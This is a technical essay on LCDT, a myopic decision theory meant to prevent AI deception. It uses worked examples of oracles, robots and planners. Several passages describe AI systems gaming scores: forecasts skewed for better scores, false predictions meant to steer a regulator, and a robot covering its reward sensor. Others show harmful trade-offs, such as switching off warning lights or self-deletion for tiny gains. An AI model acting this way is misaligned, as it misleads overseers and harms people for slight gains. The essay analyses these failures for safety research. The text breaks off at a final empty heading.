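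For an oracle that only forecasts, it is fairly easy to describe a world that matches the planning model. Suppose a newspaper secretly replaces the oracle's forecast with a decoy drawn at random from the oracle's prior, and a scorer marks the original. The readers' behaviour is then independent of the oracle's answer and follows the probabilities in the planning model. Park and Lee study systems of this general kind, in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input. They warn that researchers may be able to define a counterfactual mathematically but not produce it in an experiment. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) asks which counterfactual quantities can be estimated by physical experiment. By that standard the forecasting oracle does better than the system with the kite, because an experimenter can show readers a decoy forecast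 but can't give the person an intact kite to move while the same kite is in ashes.

The decoy newspaper still differs from the real one because its readers react to a forecast the oracle didn't give, whereas in the full model they react to the one it did. This third fault, a disagreement between the planning model and what the system knows, occurs in every LCDT system whenever the cut changes anything. Byrnes objected to this fault. He sees causality as part of a world model, not as a separate layer on top of it. He argued that a system able to work out causes for itself would also realise that an arrow belongs wherever LCDT removed one.

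Byrnes nevertheless suggested a way to make sense of such a system by comparing it to the smoking-lesion problem, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. Someone who follows CDT and enjoys smoking will smoke. They accept that smokers are more likely to have cancer, but don't count this against smoking, because their choice doesn't cause the lesion. An LCDT system might similarly predict that the person won't move the kite if the system burns it, without treating the fire as the reason.

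Byrnes's comparison holds exactly if a hidden fact takes the place of the lesion. Suppose that with probability 10% this fact makes the system burn the kite and also leaves the person without one. Someone who learns that the system chose to burn will expect the person not to move the kite. But if the system calculates the effect of burning as CDT requires, the hidden fact keeps its 10% chance, so the kite exists with probability 0.9 and the person moves it with probability 0.6. These two predictions are consistent, but only because the hidden fact has already settled whether there is a kite, so burning it makes no difference. The smoking-lesion graph is also true in its own story, whereas Byrnes called the LCDT system's graph "wildly implausible".

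Collman described a system that is nearly certain the kite is gone and fairly certain the person is flying it. Hubinger wrote in response that he was "pretty willing to bite the bullet". He therefore accepts that the planning model may not match any real world, and that the system has more accurate beliefs than the model reflects. He argues in defence that the fault arises only when the system makes decisions, and that such a system could still imitate HCH.

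### What an impossible case does to a decision

Hubinger's defence protects what the system knows, but the system's outputs come from its decisions, so a fault in how it decides can still do damage. Holtman pointed out that a causal model never crashes and always computes a score for every possible action. But he worried that the score may be meaningless, because the planning model's rules may receive inputs unlike anything in their training data. He warned that the results could be ineffective, inappropriate or even dangerous.

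Suppose the system earns points from a learned judge of kite displays. If the kite is intact, the judge gives 5 points when the person moves it and 1 when the person gesticulates. If the kite is burnt and the person gesticulates, the judge gives 0. In the full model, leaving the kite alone earns about 3.7 points on average and burning it earns 0, so a CDT system would leave it alone.

The planning model also needs a score for a person moving a burnt kite. The judge has never seen this, so a learned rule will produce some number r that no training example constrained. Leaving the kite alone is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 points, and burning it is worth 0.6r, so whether the system burns the kite depends entirely on whether r is above about 5.7.

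Not every LCDT decision is arbitrary. If the judge gave few points whenever there was no kite, the system would leave the kite alone, as it should. Holtman also saw some benefit in a wrong model, since the right kind of "garbage" can suppress dangerous motives in a system that otherwise does its job well. He treated coherence as a matter of degree, and considered the model used by his own counterfactual planners more plausible than what LCDT's cuts produce. His model leaves the physical world unchanged but has different software running inside the system's computer.

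Imitating HCH, the use Hubinger had in mind, may not avoid the problem entirely. Collman considered a system adjusting a simulation that contains parts that count as agents. An adjustment might make an event 99% likely by a direct path, while the model still assigns it a 50% chance by a path through one of those agents. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern, but only for a system that runs agents inside itself. A system might instead predict an agent without running it, though he allowed that doing this efficiently might be impossible.

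### Collman's repair

Collman also suggested a way to remove the contradiction. The designer adds a variable directly after the system's decision and gives it an agent label. This variable predicts which options other agents will have in future. Wherever the designer has a choice in how to draw the graph, they make effects on the world pass through this variable. The model then works out everything else from the predicted options.

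In the kite example, suppose the person won't fly the kite for another two months. In the model, burning it today would first change the prediction of what the person will be able to do then. That prediction would determine whether the kite exists now and what happens to it in between. The new variable has to be a prediction because the person's options come later than the fire, and a later event can't cause an earlier one.

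LCDT then cuts the arrow from the decision to the predicted options. With the same 10% prior, there is a 0.9 probability that the person will be able to fly the kite, whatever the system does. The kite exists in exactly those cases, and the person moves it in two thirds of them, so the probability that they move it is 0.6, as before. The model no longer assigns any probability to someone moving a kite that doesn't exist.

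With this repair, the system no longer predicts that burning the kite will burn it. It also misses the effects of most other actions, because most actions change what somebody will be able to do later. Collman worried that the repair might be too limiting, since the system would treat its actions as having almost no effect. He also doubted that it would help with harmful side effects.

What the oracle loses depends on how the scorer gets its answer. If the scorer takes the answer directly from the oracle, the model can keep the arrow from answer to score, and the oracle in the stock-market example still answers "down". But the scorer might read the answer in the newspaper instead. Printing "up" gives readers the option of quoting an "up" forecast, so the repaired model derives the printed page from people's predicted options. In that model, the page is the same whichever answer the oracle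 gives, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the accurate one.

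## Errors in predicting how people respond to an answer

An oracle that only makes forecasts may never meet an impossible case like the burnt kite, but it still loses accuracy when LCDT cuts the arrow from its answer to its readers. A short calculation shows how much. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast p of a bank run, and depositors' reactions make the true probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

If the published forecast is 0%, the chance of a bank run is still 20%, and every 10 percentage points added to the forecast raise the actual chance by 5 points. This curve has one fixed point, at 40%, where the forecast equals the actual chance. It is simpler than the bank-run curve that Oesterheld and colleagues used, which had three fixed points.

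### How large the error is

A consequence-blind oracle calculates the chance of a run by averaging f over its prior over its own outputs. Because f is a straight line, only the mean of that prior, μ, matters. In the planning model, the chance of a run is therefore 0.2 + 0.5μ whatever forecast the oracle gives. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the oracle's best report is exactly that number.

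Bank runs are rare, so assume the prior puts most of its weight on low forecasts and has a mean of 0.1. The oracle then reports 0.25. Once depositors read that forecast, the true probability of a run is 0.2 + 0.125, or 0.325, so the forecast is 7.5 percentage points too low.

For any straight line f(p) = a + bp, a blind oracle that reports r makes an error of

f(r) − r = b(r − μ).

The slope b measures how strongly people react, and r − μ is the difference between the forecast people actually read and the average forecast they read in the planning model. In the example, b is 0.5 and r − μ is 0.15. If f is curved, the error depends on the whole prior, not just its mean, but it can't exceed the steepest slope of f times the average distance between r and the forecasts in the prior.

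A strong reaction doesn't always produce a large error, so a small error doesn't show that the oracle has little influence. If p\* is the fixed point, the error also equals b(1 − b)(p\* − μ), which for slopes between 0 and 1 is largest at one half. With a slope of 0.9 and the same fixed point and prior, the oracle reports 13% and the true chance is about 16%. The forecast is nearly right because depositors react strongly enough to make almost any forecast nearly come true.

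The error is larger when people's reactions make the predicted event less likely. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of drivers who avoid a road because a navigation system predicts congestion there. If the chance of a traffic jam is 0.6 − 0.5p, the fixed point is again 0.4. A blind oracle with the same prior mean of 0.1 predicts a jam with probability 0.55, and the true chance is then 0.325. The error of 22.5 percentage points is three times the error in the bank example, although people react just as strongly.

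### Better scores from worse forecasts

It might seem that an oracle that takes its influence into account must forecast better. That depends on what it does with the knowledge. Suppose developers score the oracle by squared error, which is (p − 1)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't, and lower is better. If the true chance is q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

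Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.5p cancels the p² terms and leaves 0.2 + 0.1p. A consequence-aware oracle that minimises this expression reports 0, meaning that a run is impossible. This report keeps depositors as calm as they can be, but the bank still has a 20% chance of a run.

The logarithmic rule has no upper limit on the penalty for such extreme mistakes, so an oracle scored by it doesn't report 0. The oracle still reports a number well below the truth, as the table shows.

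| Oracle | Report | True chance of a run | Gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, with a prior mean of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Aware, minimising squared error | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Aware, maximising the logarithmic score | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Reporting the fixed point | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Only the fixed point is calibrated here, yet it has the worst score of the four. Expected squared error is the sum of (p − q)², which measures miscalibration, and q(1 − q), which measures the event's uncertainty. Normally a forecaster can change only the miscalibration. An oracle whose readers respond to its answer can also make the event less uncertain, and in this example that reduces its expected error by more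 than the miscalibration adds.

The reassuring forecast of 0 is good for the bank only by luck. If the curve were 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected squared error would be 0.3 − 0.1p, so the same oracle would report that a run was certain. The chance of a run would then be 80%, whereas an honest forecast of 60% would have kept it at 60%.

In the original example, the blind oracle is closer to the truth than the aware oracle that minimises squared error, whatever the prior. The blind oracle's error is at most 15 points, reached when it is sure that it will print 100%. The result doesn't carry over to every aware oracle. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), describe one that models its influence correctly but adjusts its report only to match its beliefs, never to change the outcome. They show that such an oracle can settle only on a fixed point, so here it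 would report 0.4. The false forecasts therefore come from using knowledge of the influence to get a better score, not from having that knowledge.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured how large these errors get by simulating oracles that maximise a quadratic score, which ranks forecasts just as squared error does. For yes-or-no questions, they made the true probability a linear function of the reported one, with slopes from 0 to 1, a family that includes the bank example. At a slope of 0.5, the largest possible gap between the two probabilities is 25 percentage points, which the oracle approaches when the fixed point is close to one half. For questions with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random patterns of influence, of which 948 finished running. The distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10, and for half of the patterns it lay between about 0.04 and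 0.14. The position of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did. These are simple simulations with a perfect optimiser, so they show that large errors are easy to produce but don't measure how often a trained system would make them.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule designed by Oesterheld and colleagues can shrink the gap, but its penalties for misreporting grow exponentially as the forecast rises. To keep the gap within one point at a slope of 0.5, the rule must penalize a small misreport near two thirds more than 60 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect.

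### Which questions suffer

A blind oracle loses something only when somebody reads its forecast, acts on it, and thereby affects the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, holds that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people, which is too broad a condition for estimating this loss. The oracle loses nothing when it forecasts an eclipse or estimates how many people were born last month, because no reader can change the answer. It also loses nothing if nobody sees the forecast until the event is over.

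When readers react weakly, the error is small. With a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the same fixed point and prior, the bank forecast would be off by 1.4 points. Most forecasters would be pleased with an error that small, and other sources of error would probably hide it.

Even trained professionals' decisions can depend heavily on the answer they see. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) surveyed hospital clinicians about treatment decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 of them to see inaccurate AI predictions and 134 to use a system that withheld the inaccurate ones. Clinicians treated patients correctly more often when the system withheld its mistakes, in 55% of cases (uncertainty interval 40% to 69%), but they also became more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. People therefore react to a refusal to answer too,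 so an oracle can't avoid influencing them by staying silent.

People react strongly to warnings, and a warning is far from the oracle's usual report. Suppose a village has a 90% chance of flood deaths if nobody expects a flood, but people leave when they hear a warning, so the chance is 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the chance the oracle reports. An oracle that rarely warns anyone might have a prior mean of 0.05 for p. It reports 86%, most of the village leaves, and the true chance falls to about 21%. The forecast is wrong by 65 points, but it is only 4 points below the chance of deaths if nobody warned the village, and the villagers may find that estimate more useful than the fixed point of 50%. If the prior could depend on the weather, the oracle would expect to give a warning before a flood, and its report would be closer to the fixed point.

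The errors are worse in advice and negotiation, where the outcome depends on how the response changes with the words. For example, a shop might send the oracle's answer straight to a buyer as the asking price and score the oracle by the revenue. The buyer accepts a price of 100 90% of the time and a price of 200 20% of the time. If the prior treats the two prices as equally likely, the planning model averages the two acceptance rates and gives either price a 55% chance of being accepted. The oracle therefore asks for 200, with a predicted average revenue of 110. The actual average is 40, compared with 90 for a price of 100. If advice is scored only by what the reader does, the oracle is indifferent between possible answers, as in Approval-Direction.

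### Asking about someone else's forecast

Because LCDT cuts only the oracle's own influence, the oracle can still work out how people respond to what others publish. A blind oracle gets "How likely is a run on this bank?" wrong, but it can use its full model to answer "How likely would a run be if the central bank published a forecast of 40%?" correctly, even if depositors treat the two publishers alike. The answer to that second question is 40%. The oracle could also answer that a published forecast of 10% would lead to a 25% chance of a run. If the editor knows that the chance of a run is a linear function of the published forecast, those two answers are enough to find the fixed point, and the newspaper can print 40% without the oracle having considered its own influence.

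The method works only if depositors don't also read the oracle's replies. It also assumes that they trust the central bank as much as they trust the oracle, which they may not. The forum post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) suggests a related method, in which the user first asks what will happen if everyone ignores the system's predictions, and then what will happen if people take a particular action.

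Stating the condition also removes an ambiguity that misleads people. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), consider a caseworker who learns that a newly unemployed person has a high risk of staying out of work. The prediction could mean that the person will stay unemployed unless somebody helps, or whatever anybody does. The caseworker would offer the person a training place under the first reading but give it to somebody else under the second. Zezulka and Genin argue that risk-prediction systems should instead predict what would happen under each available choice. People with different aims could then use the same predictions.

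Blindness is an advantage when an oracle could improve its score by steering a decision with a false prediction. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a run is with a deposit guarantee and without one, then picks the safer option. The true figures are 30% with the guarantee and 95% without. An aware oracle scored by squared error expects a better score if the regulator refuses the guarantee, because a near-certain run is easier to predict. It can therefore claim that a run is 99% likely with the guarantee. The regulator then won't offer the guarantee, so nobody will test the claim. Othman and Sandholm described this kind of incentive in 2010, and *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes removing it by using several predictors. A blind oracle doesn't have the incentive, because it treats the regulator's choice as independent of its answer. As long as its model gives both options some chance, it expects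 the best score from reporting 30% and 95%.

### Learning how people react

To answer such questions, an oracle needs the curve f in its full model, but it may not be able to learn f from past records. If it always gives the same answer in the same circumstances, it never observes what a different answer would have done. Suppose it has forecast a 25% chance of a run for each of a thousand similar banks, and 325 of them had runs. This fits f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, but it fits equally well with a flat 32.5%, which would mean forecasts have no effect, and with 0.45 − 0.5p, which would mean higher forecasts make runs less likely.

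Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), prove a general version of this. In their model, an outcome depends on both a person's characteristics and a prediction about them. If the prediction is a fixed function of the characteristics, the data can't separate the two effects without further assumptions.

They also calculate the extra loss of a system that learned from outcomes under an old predictor, once a new predictor replaces it. With squared error and a linear effect of strength α, this loss is α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. This is the square of the blind oracle's error b(r − μ), with the old predictor's output in place of the prior mean. The blind oracle makes the same mistake as a forecaster whose training data are out of date. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*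 (2026) describes performative prediction in general as a cycle like this, in which developers fit a model and its use then changes the data. Developers can respond by retraining repeatedly, but that could also undo the blindness.

One possible remedy is to record each prediction and give it to the learning system as another input. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this using census data on income. They trained one predictor on the real incomes and another on randomly shuffled ones, then simulated outcomes that depended on the predictions to a degree they chose. They trained the learning system on 200,000 examples produced under the first predictor and tested it on outcomes produced under the second.

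When the first predictor was a fixed linear function of the characteristics, adding its predictions as an input made the results worse than leaving them out. The system had learned to copy the old prediction and scale it up, which failed as soon as the predictor changed. But adding the predictions did recover their effect under any one of three conditions:

- **Random noise.** The first predictor added some randomness to its output, and even a small amount was enough.
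- **Extra complexity.** The first predictor was a more complicated function of the characteristics than their direct effect on the outcome.
- **Rounding.** The first predictor gave only discrete values, so people who were almost identical could get different predictions.

In all three cases the system did about as well as one trained directly on outcomes under the second predictor. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the researchers wrote the effect of the predictions into the simulation. Their model also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. Bank runs break this assumption, since depositors watch one another and a run at one bank can frighten customers of another.

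To add noise, a newspaper would have to print oracle forecasts that are slightly wrong on purpose. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues raise the same difficulty for lenders, who would have to set interest rates partly at random, which regulation doesn't allow. Rounding is easier to accept. If the newspaper prints only multiples of 10%, two banks with almost the same accounts may get forecasts of 20% and 30%, and comparing what happens to them shows how depositors react to the forecasts near that boundary.

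### When a forecast stays accurate and does harm

Developers may miss errors of this kind if they only check whether forecasts stay accurate in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a medical model can keep or even improve its apparent accuracy while the decisions based on it harm patients.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are severe, the hospital now wants to keep the treatment for those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours survive longer, so the hospital stops treating those with fast-growing ones. But radiotherapy works only on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital now treats only patients who can't benefit.

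Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without. When the model leads the hospital to stop treating fast-growing tumours, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because more of the patients the model ranked lower die within six months.

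A calibration check would catch this, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that fits the historical data perfectly can stay calibrated in use only if the new policy treats the same patients as before, or changes treatment only where treatment makes no difference. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment was useless for deciding treatment. This is a mathematical result with an illustration, not a study of patient records, and it covers only hospitals that reserve treatment for patients with good prospects.

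The same check would expose the blind bank oracle, because runs follow 32.5% of its 25% forecasts. It wouldn't expose an oracle that reports fixed points, because those forecasts are calibrated even when they do harm. Zezulka and Genin illustrate this with pneumonia patients who also have asthma. Hospital records showed that few of these patients died, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records would call them low-risk. If doctors then sent them home, many would die, and the deaths would show that the model was wrong. A self-consistent forecast would instead give these patients a moderate risk, leading doctors to provide a moderate level of care, and the predicted number would die. The forecast would be accurate, but the patients would be worse off than before the model existed.

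### How a blind oracle can still reach a fixed point

A blind oracle can still make a self-fulfilling forecast, which blindness was supposed to prevent, if it predicts its own outputs well. A capable system's prior over its outputs might be very accurate. If the oracle is certain that it will report r, the chance of a run in its planning model is f(r). It reports that chance, so its certainty is correct only if f(r) = r. A blind bank oracle that predicts itself perfectly therefore reports 0.4.

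An oracle can also get to 0.4 without recognising itself. Hudson and Treutlein describe an oracle with an accurate model of the world, including the machine it runs on, that doesn't connect this machine with its own choice of answer. To forecast a run, it has to predict what the newspaper will print, so it models a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on. If the innermost copy uses a prior mean of 0.1, it reports 0.25. The next copy out predicts that depositors will read this figure and reports 0.325, and the one after that reports 0.3625. Each layer halves the distance to 0.4, and after ten layers the forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of it. The ordinary blind oracle takes only the first step and reports 0.25.

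The layers settle in this way if the slope of f is between −1 and 1. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the oracle reaches, as the starting prior did in the stock-market example. On Oesterheld and colleagues' curve, a chain that starts below 60% ends near 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends near 90%. No part of the system has compared the two outcomes and chosen a bank run. Hudson and Treutlein think this could make such an oracle safer than one that picks the fixed point with the best score, but they find it worrying because nobody knows in advance which fixed point it will reach.

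A second predictor can take the place of the copy. Hudson and Treutlein imagine two AI companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as though nobody will read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other's. In the bank example, if the first oracle predicts that the second will answer 0.25, it answers 0.325, which gives the second reason to revise its answer. The two answers are consistent only when both are 0.4. LCDT doesn't prevent this because neither oracle reads the other's output, so the causal diagram has no arrow between them for LCDT to cut.

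The second predictor doesn't have to be similar to the first, if the first believes it is reliable. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a system that makes forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until every part is plausible. In its example, an important person is about to consult a second predictor with an excellent record and act on its prediction. Any story in which that predictor turns out wrong looks implausible, so the system changes either the prediction or the later events until they agree. In the comments, the author conceded that this might not always happen, since a change that makes one part more plausible can make another less so. But a fixed point, where the prediction and the later events agree, would still be among the most plausible stories, and a good search would tend to find it.

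Hudson and Treutlein suggest stopping the regress by replacing every reference to the oracle's own predictions with a prior or with a simpler oracle, so that the chain ends after one step. Other predictors can also continue the regress, so designers would have to replace their predictions too, even though people do read them. If depositors have already seen a forecast from a rival's oracle that puts the chance of a run at 40%, and they believe it, the chance is 40%. An oracle whose model replaces that forecast with a prior mean of 10% would still report 25%.

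## Planning with tools and collaborators that are agents

A plan that depends on someone else's help may fail completely if the planner sees no point in asking for it, whereas a forecast can be a few points off and still be useful. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives the example of a system that cannot ask a human to open a door, even though its full model includes the fact that people usually open doors when asked.

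### Asking someone to open a door

Suppose a delivery robot is outside a closed door, with a person on the other side. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if the robot asks, and with probability 0.05 if it doesn't, since they may happen to come out anyway. If the robot's prior gives asking a probability of 0.5, the chance that the door opens in the planning model is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475,

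whatever the robot does.

A successful delivery is worth one point. If asking is free, the robot is indifferent between asking and staying silent. If asking uses energy worth 0.001 points, the robot scores asking at 0.474 and silence at 0.475, so it stays silent. A CDT robot would score asking at 0.899 and silence at 0.05, so it would ask. Changing the first robot's prior doesn't help, because under any prior it considers the door equally likely to open whether or not it asks.

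The robot also counts on help that it never requests. Suppose it could use a back entrance, which works 40% of the time. Its planning model gives waiting silently at the door a 47.5% chance of success, so the robot waits. The actual chance is 5%. A robot that expected no help would use the back entrance and succeed eight times as often.

A more accurate prior corrects this false expectation. If the robot learns from experience that it rarely asks, its prior on asking falls. Once that prior is below about 41%, the robot prefers the back entrance, but it still never asks.

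### Delegating, clarifying and calculating

The same thing happens when the helper is another AI model. Suppose a system needs some software written, and the program that runs it always passes its instructions to a coding model. Careful instructions produce working code 95% of the time, and careless ones 40% of the time. If its prior treats the two as equally likely, the planning model estimates a 67.5% chance of working code for both. Careful instructions take longer to write, so the system sends careless ones, and the code usually fails. Operators might find this harder to notice than a refusal to delegate, because the system appears to be using its collaborator normally. If the system could also send nothing, it would do that and still wait for the code.

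A clarifying question helps only by changing two later decisions, the user's reply and the system's action. Suppose a user wants a flight to San José, which could mean the city in California or the one in Costa Rica, and the system considers the two equally likely. Asking would settle the matter but carries a penalty of 0.01 points. LCDT treats both the user's reply and the system's booking as independent of the question. If the prior probability of asking is one half, the planning model gives a 75% chance of the right booking whether or not the system asks. The system therefore guesses to avoid the penalty, and is wrong half the time. If the user had mentioned Costa Rica unprompted, the system would have used that information, because LCDT doesn't stop a system from responding to what people have already said.

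An LCDT system can fail to use a calculator, even though the calculator has no agent label. Suppose the system multiplies correctly 80% of the time by itself, while the calculator is always right but using it deducts 0.01 points. If the calculator's result goes straight into the answer, the system compares 0.99 with 0.8 and uses the calculator. But if the system has to read the result and then write the answer, the writing is a separate, later decision. LCDT cuts the arrow from the calculation to that decision, just as it did when an oracle considered looking something up, so the system sees no benefit in using the calculator.

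A system could partly avoid this problem by writing a complete program in a single output, including every calculation and every use of the results. No decision would then come between the output and the final result, so the system could compare programs by what they do. But it would have to foresee everything the program needed, because it couldn't plan to inspect a result and then think again.

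Collman suggested a way to let restricted systems work together, though he had in mind agents that a system might create inside a simulation. Each LCDT system would have a rank and would cut its arrows to every agent except LCDT systems of higher rank. A system of rank 1 could then choose careful instructions for a coding model of rank 2, while both still ignored their influence on people. Collman thought the idea probably wouldn't work. Even if it did, it would help only with collaborators that developers had built this way, and the robot still couldn't ask a person to open a door.

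### Which tools count as agents

Developers increasingly build systems that work with other AI systems. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out that people already use agents based on large language models (LLMs) to browse the web and write code. How much LCDT would impair a system in 2026 depends on which of its tools have the agent label. By the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, a tool is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions influenced the world in a different way. Applied to common tools, the test gives roughly these results:

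| Tool | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, compiler or database query | No | It follows the same rule whatever its results lead to. |
| Search engine | Borderline | A fixed index doesn't adapt, but a ranking that developers keep retraining on users' clicks does. |
| Language model that gives one reply | Borderline | Its weights are fixed, but training adapted them to what earned good scores. |
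| Coding or web-browsing agent | Yes | It chooses its own steps and changes them when they fail. |
| User, colleague or contractor | Yes | People change what they do when its effects change. |

It is uncertain whether language models count as agents. Under the test, a trained policy that has stopped learning generally isn't an agent, but a model can adapt without changing its weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play a repeated game against many randomly chosen strategies. It learned to infer its opponent's type from the moves so far and switch to the best reply within the same game. After the researchers froze its weights, a new opponent could still exploit its habit of adapting. An observer would probably call this model an agent after watching a hundred moves, though a single move might look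 like the output of a fixed rule.

A tool can also have an agent behind it. A clerk may read what a web form sends, or the program that receives it may pass it to a language model. If the full model includes the clerk, LCDT cuts the arrow from the system's decision to the clerk's, and the form seems useless. If the full model leaves the clerk out, the system can plan to use the form, but it can also choose a plan that misleads the clerk without representing that the clerk exists.

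### The system's later self

Even when a system works alone, any plan with more than one step depends on its own later decisions. LCDT treats these like another agent's decisions, so the system can't plan to influence them. The system still uses its prior to predict them, and that prediction determines whether a long plan seems worthwhile.

The post uses the example of a system deciding whether to start building a paperclip factory. Suppose laying the foundations today costs 1 point, and the factory is worth 10 points if the system finishes it tomorrow. If the prior probability of doing tomorrow's work is r, starting today has an expected value of 10r − 1. Tomorrow's costs don't affect the choice, because the planning model assigns the same probability to tomorrow's work whether or not the system starts today.

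If the system's prior is that it will do nothing after the present step, r is 0 and it doesn't start. If its prior is that it will carry on, say with r = 0.8, starting is worth 7 points. The next day, the foundations are there and the system has good reason to finish, so the prior is roughly right. LCDT allows the plan because no agent stands between the foundations and the factory.

Byrnes saw a dilemma in these two priors, since the first also prevents careful thought and the second brings back long-term planning. Shimi called Byrnes's account of the factory "spot on" and said he didn't know how to decide where the prior should come from. Holtman expected LCDT to severely impair planning on ordinary multi-step problems, and thought the amount of impairment would depend partly on the prior.

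An intermediate prior doesn't resolve the dilemma. Suppose a plan has ten steps left after the first, and the prior gives each an independent one-half chance of being completed. The chance of completing all ten is 1 in 1,024. The system rejects most ordinary projects of this length, but it still starts any whose value if completed is more than 1,024 times what the system gives up by taking the first step. Lowering the prior rules out modest plans before ambitious ones, which are likely to worry developers more.

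A prior that the later self will carry on with the project also restores only some kinds of cooperation with that self. The system can lay foundations, stock a warehouse or leave a machine running, because these change the world directly. But it wouldn't leave itself written instructions. Even if they would raise the chance of finishing the factory from 20% to 90%, its planning model gives the same chance with or without them. An LCDT system would therefore have no reason to make the lists and plans that people rely on heavily when a project is too big to keep in mind.

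### Rewards that people give

The loss is greatest when a person judges the system's performance because, as Holtman pointed out, every policy then looks equally good to the system. Suppose a supervisor gives a cleaning robot 9 points for a clean floor and 1 point for a dirty one. If the robot's prior treats cleaning and idling as equally likely, it expects 5 points from either. Cleaning drains the battery, so it idles. The robot can update its full model after the supervisor gives it 1 point, but the next day its planning model again predicts the same reward for cleaning and idling. Holtman concluded that such a system would be uncompetitive as a tool for achieving economic goals.

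This applies to a system that plans in order to get reward. The scores in the post's diagrams stand for what the system is trying to achieve, which may differ from the reward developers use in training. Training can change a robot's habits even if the robot never expects its behaviour to affect the supervisor.

If a dirt sensor gives the points instead, the reward depends on the floor and not on anyone's decision, so the robot cleans. Many jobs have no such sensor. For a useful summary, a polite email or a comfortable chair, the best available measure is usually whether somebody likes it. A learned model of what people like could replace the person, but it would raise the same labelling problem as the content recommender's user model.

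Combining the two sources of reward can be worse than using neither. Suppose the sensor gives up to 9 points and the supervisor can take away 50 if the robot does something objectionable. The robot expects the same deduction whatever it does, so only the sensor affects its choice. If covering the sensor with a clean cloth earns 9 points and cleaning the floor earns 8, the robot covers the sensor. It has no reason to hide the cloth because it doesn't expect the supervisor to react.

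### Small gains and large harms

The covered sensor fits Collman's warning that an LCDT system would accept an arbitrarily bad outcome for people in return for a slight gain. Even if the system cares a great deal about the bad outcome, it calculates that the outcome is equally likely whatever it does, so only the slight gain affects its choice.

Suppose a system controls the warning lights at a road junction. Drivers who see the lights crash once in 10,000 trips, and drivers who don't see them crash once in five. The system loses 1,000 points per crash and saves 0.01 points of electricity per trip by leaving the lights off. If the prior on switching them off is 1%, the planning model gives a crash probability of about 0.0021 per trip whether the lights are on or off. The system therefore expects to lose 2.1 points to crashes in both cases, and it switches off the lights to save 0.01. The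 real expected loss from crashes rises from 0.1 points per trip to 200.

If its goal gives weight to health, the system still counts injuries it causes directly, such as by dropping a load on someone who has no chance to react. But LCDT makes it leave out harms that depend on what people decide afterwards, including most accidents involving misleading signals, missing warnings or bad advice.

Collman's self-deleting system makes the same kind of trade. Suppose its future answers are worth 100 points and the disk space it would free by deleting itself is worth 0.01. Its causal graph runs straight from deletion to free space, so it expects to get both the answers and the space if it deletes itself. It compares 100.01 points for deletion with 100 for staying, and chooses deletion.

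Hubinger replied that a system like this would delete itself during training, where developers could see and correct the behaviour. Collman accepted that LCDT would prevent deception, but he doubted that developers could find an LCDT system that consistently did the right thing in training. He expected unacceptable behaviour under almost any goal, in almost any environment where actions can have bad side effects on agents. Developers would need a goal that counted every such harm through a causal path that doesn't include agents. For the warning lights, they could automatically deduct points whenever the lights were off. A system with many possible actions would need a very long list of these deductions. The post itself argues against dealing with deception by blocking bad behaviours one at a time, because the list would leave large gaps.

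Hubinger's reply also depends on training containing the right situations. If an opportunity for a small but harmful gain comes up once in a million decisions, 100,000 training decisions have less than a one in ten chance of including it. The system's behavior when the opportunity did come up would then surprise the developers, even though the system had hidden nothing. His answer to Collman was to give the system a narrower job, imitating HCH, in which it can affect only one score without going through an agent. That avoids the problem by excluding most tasks in which a system acts in the world on its own.

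### A simulated factory with a blind planner

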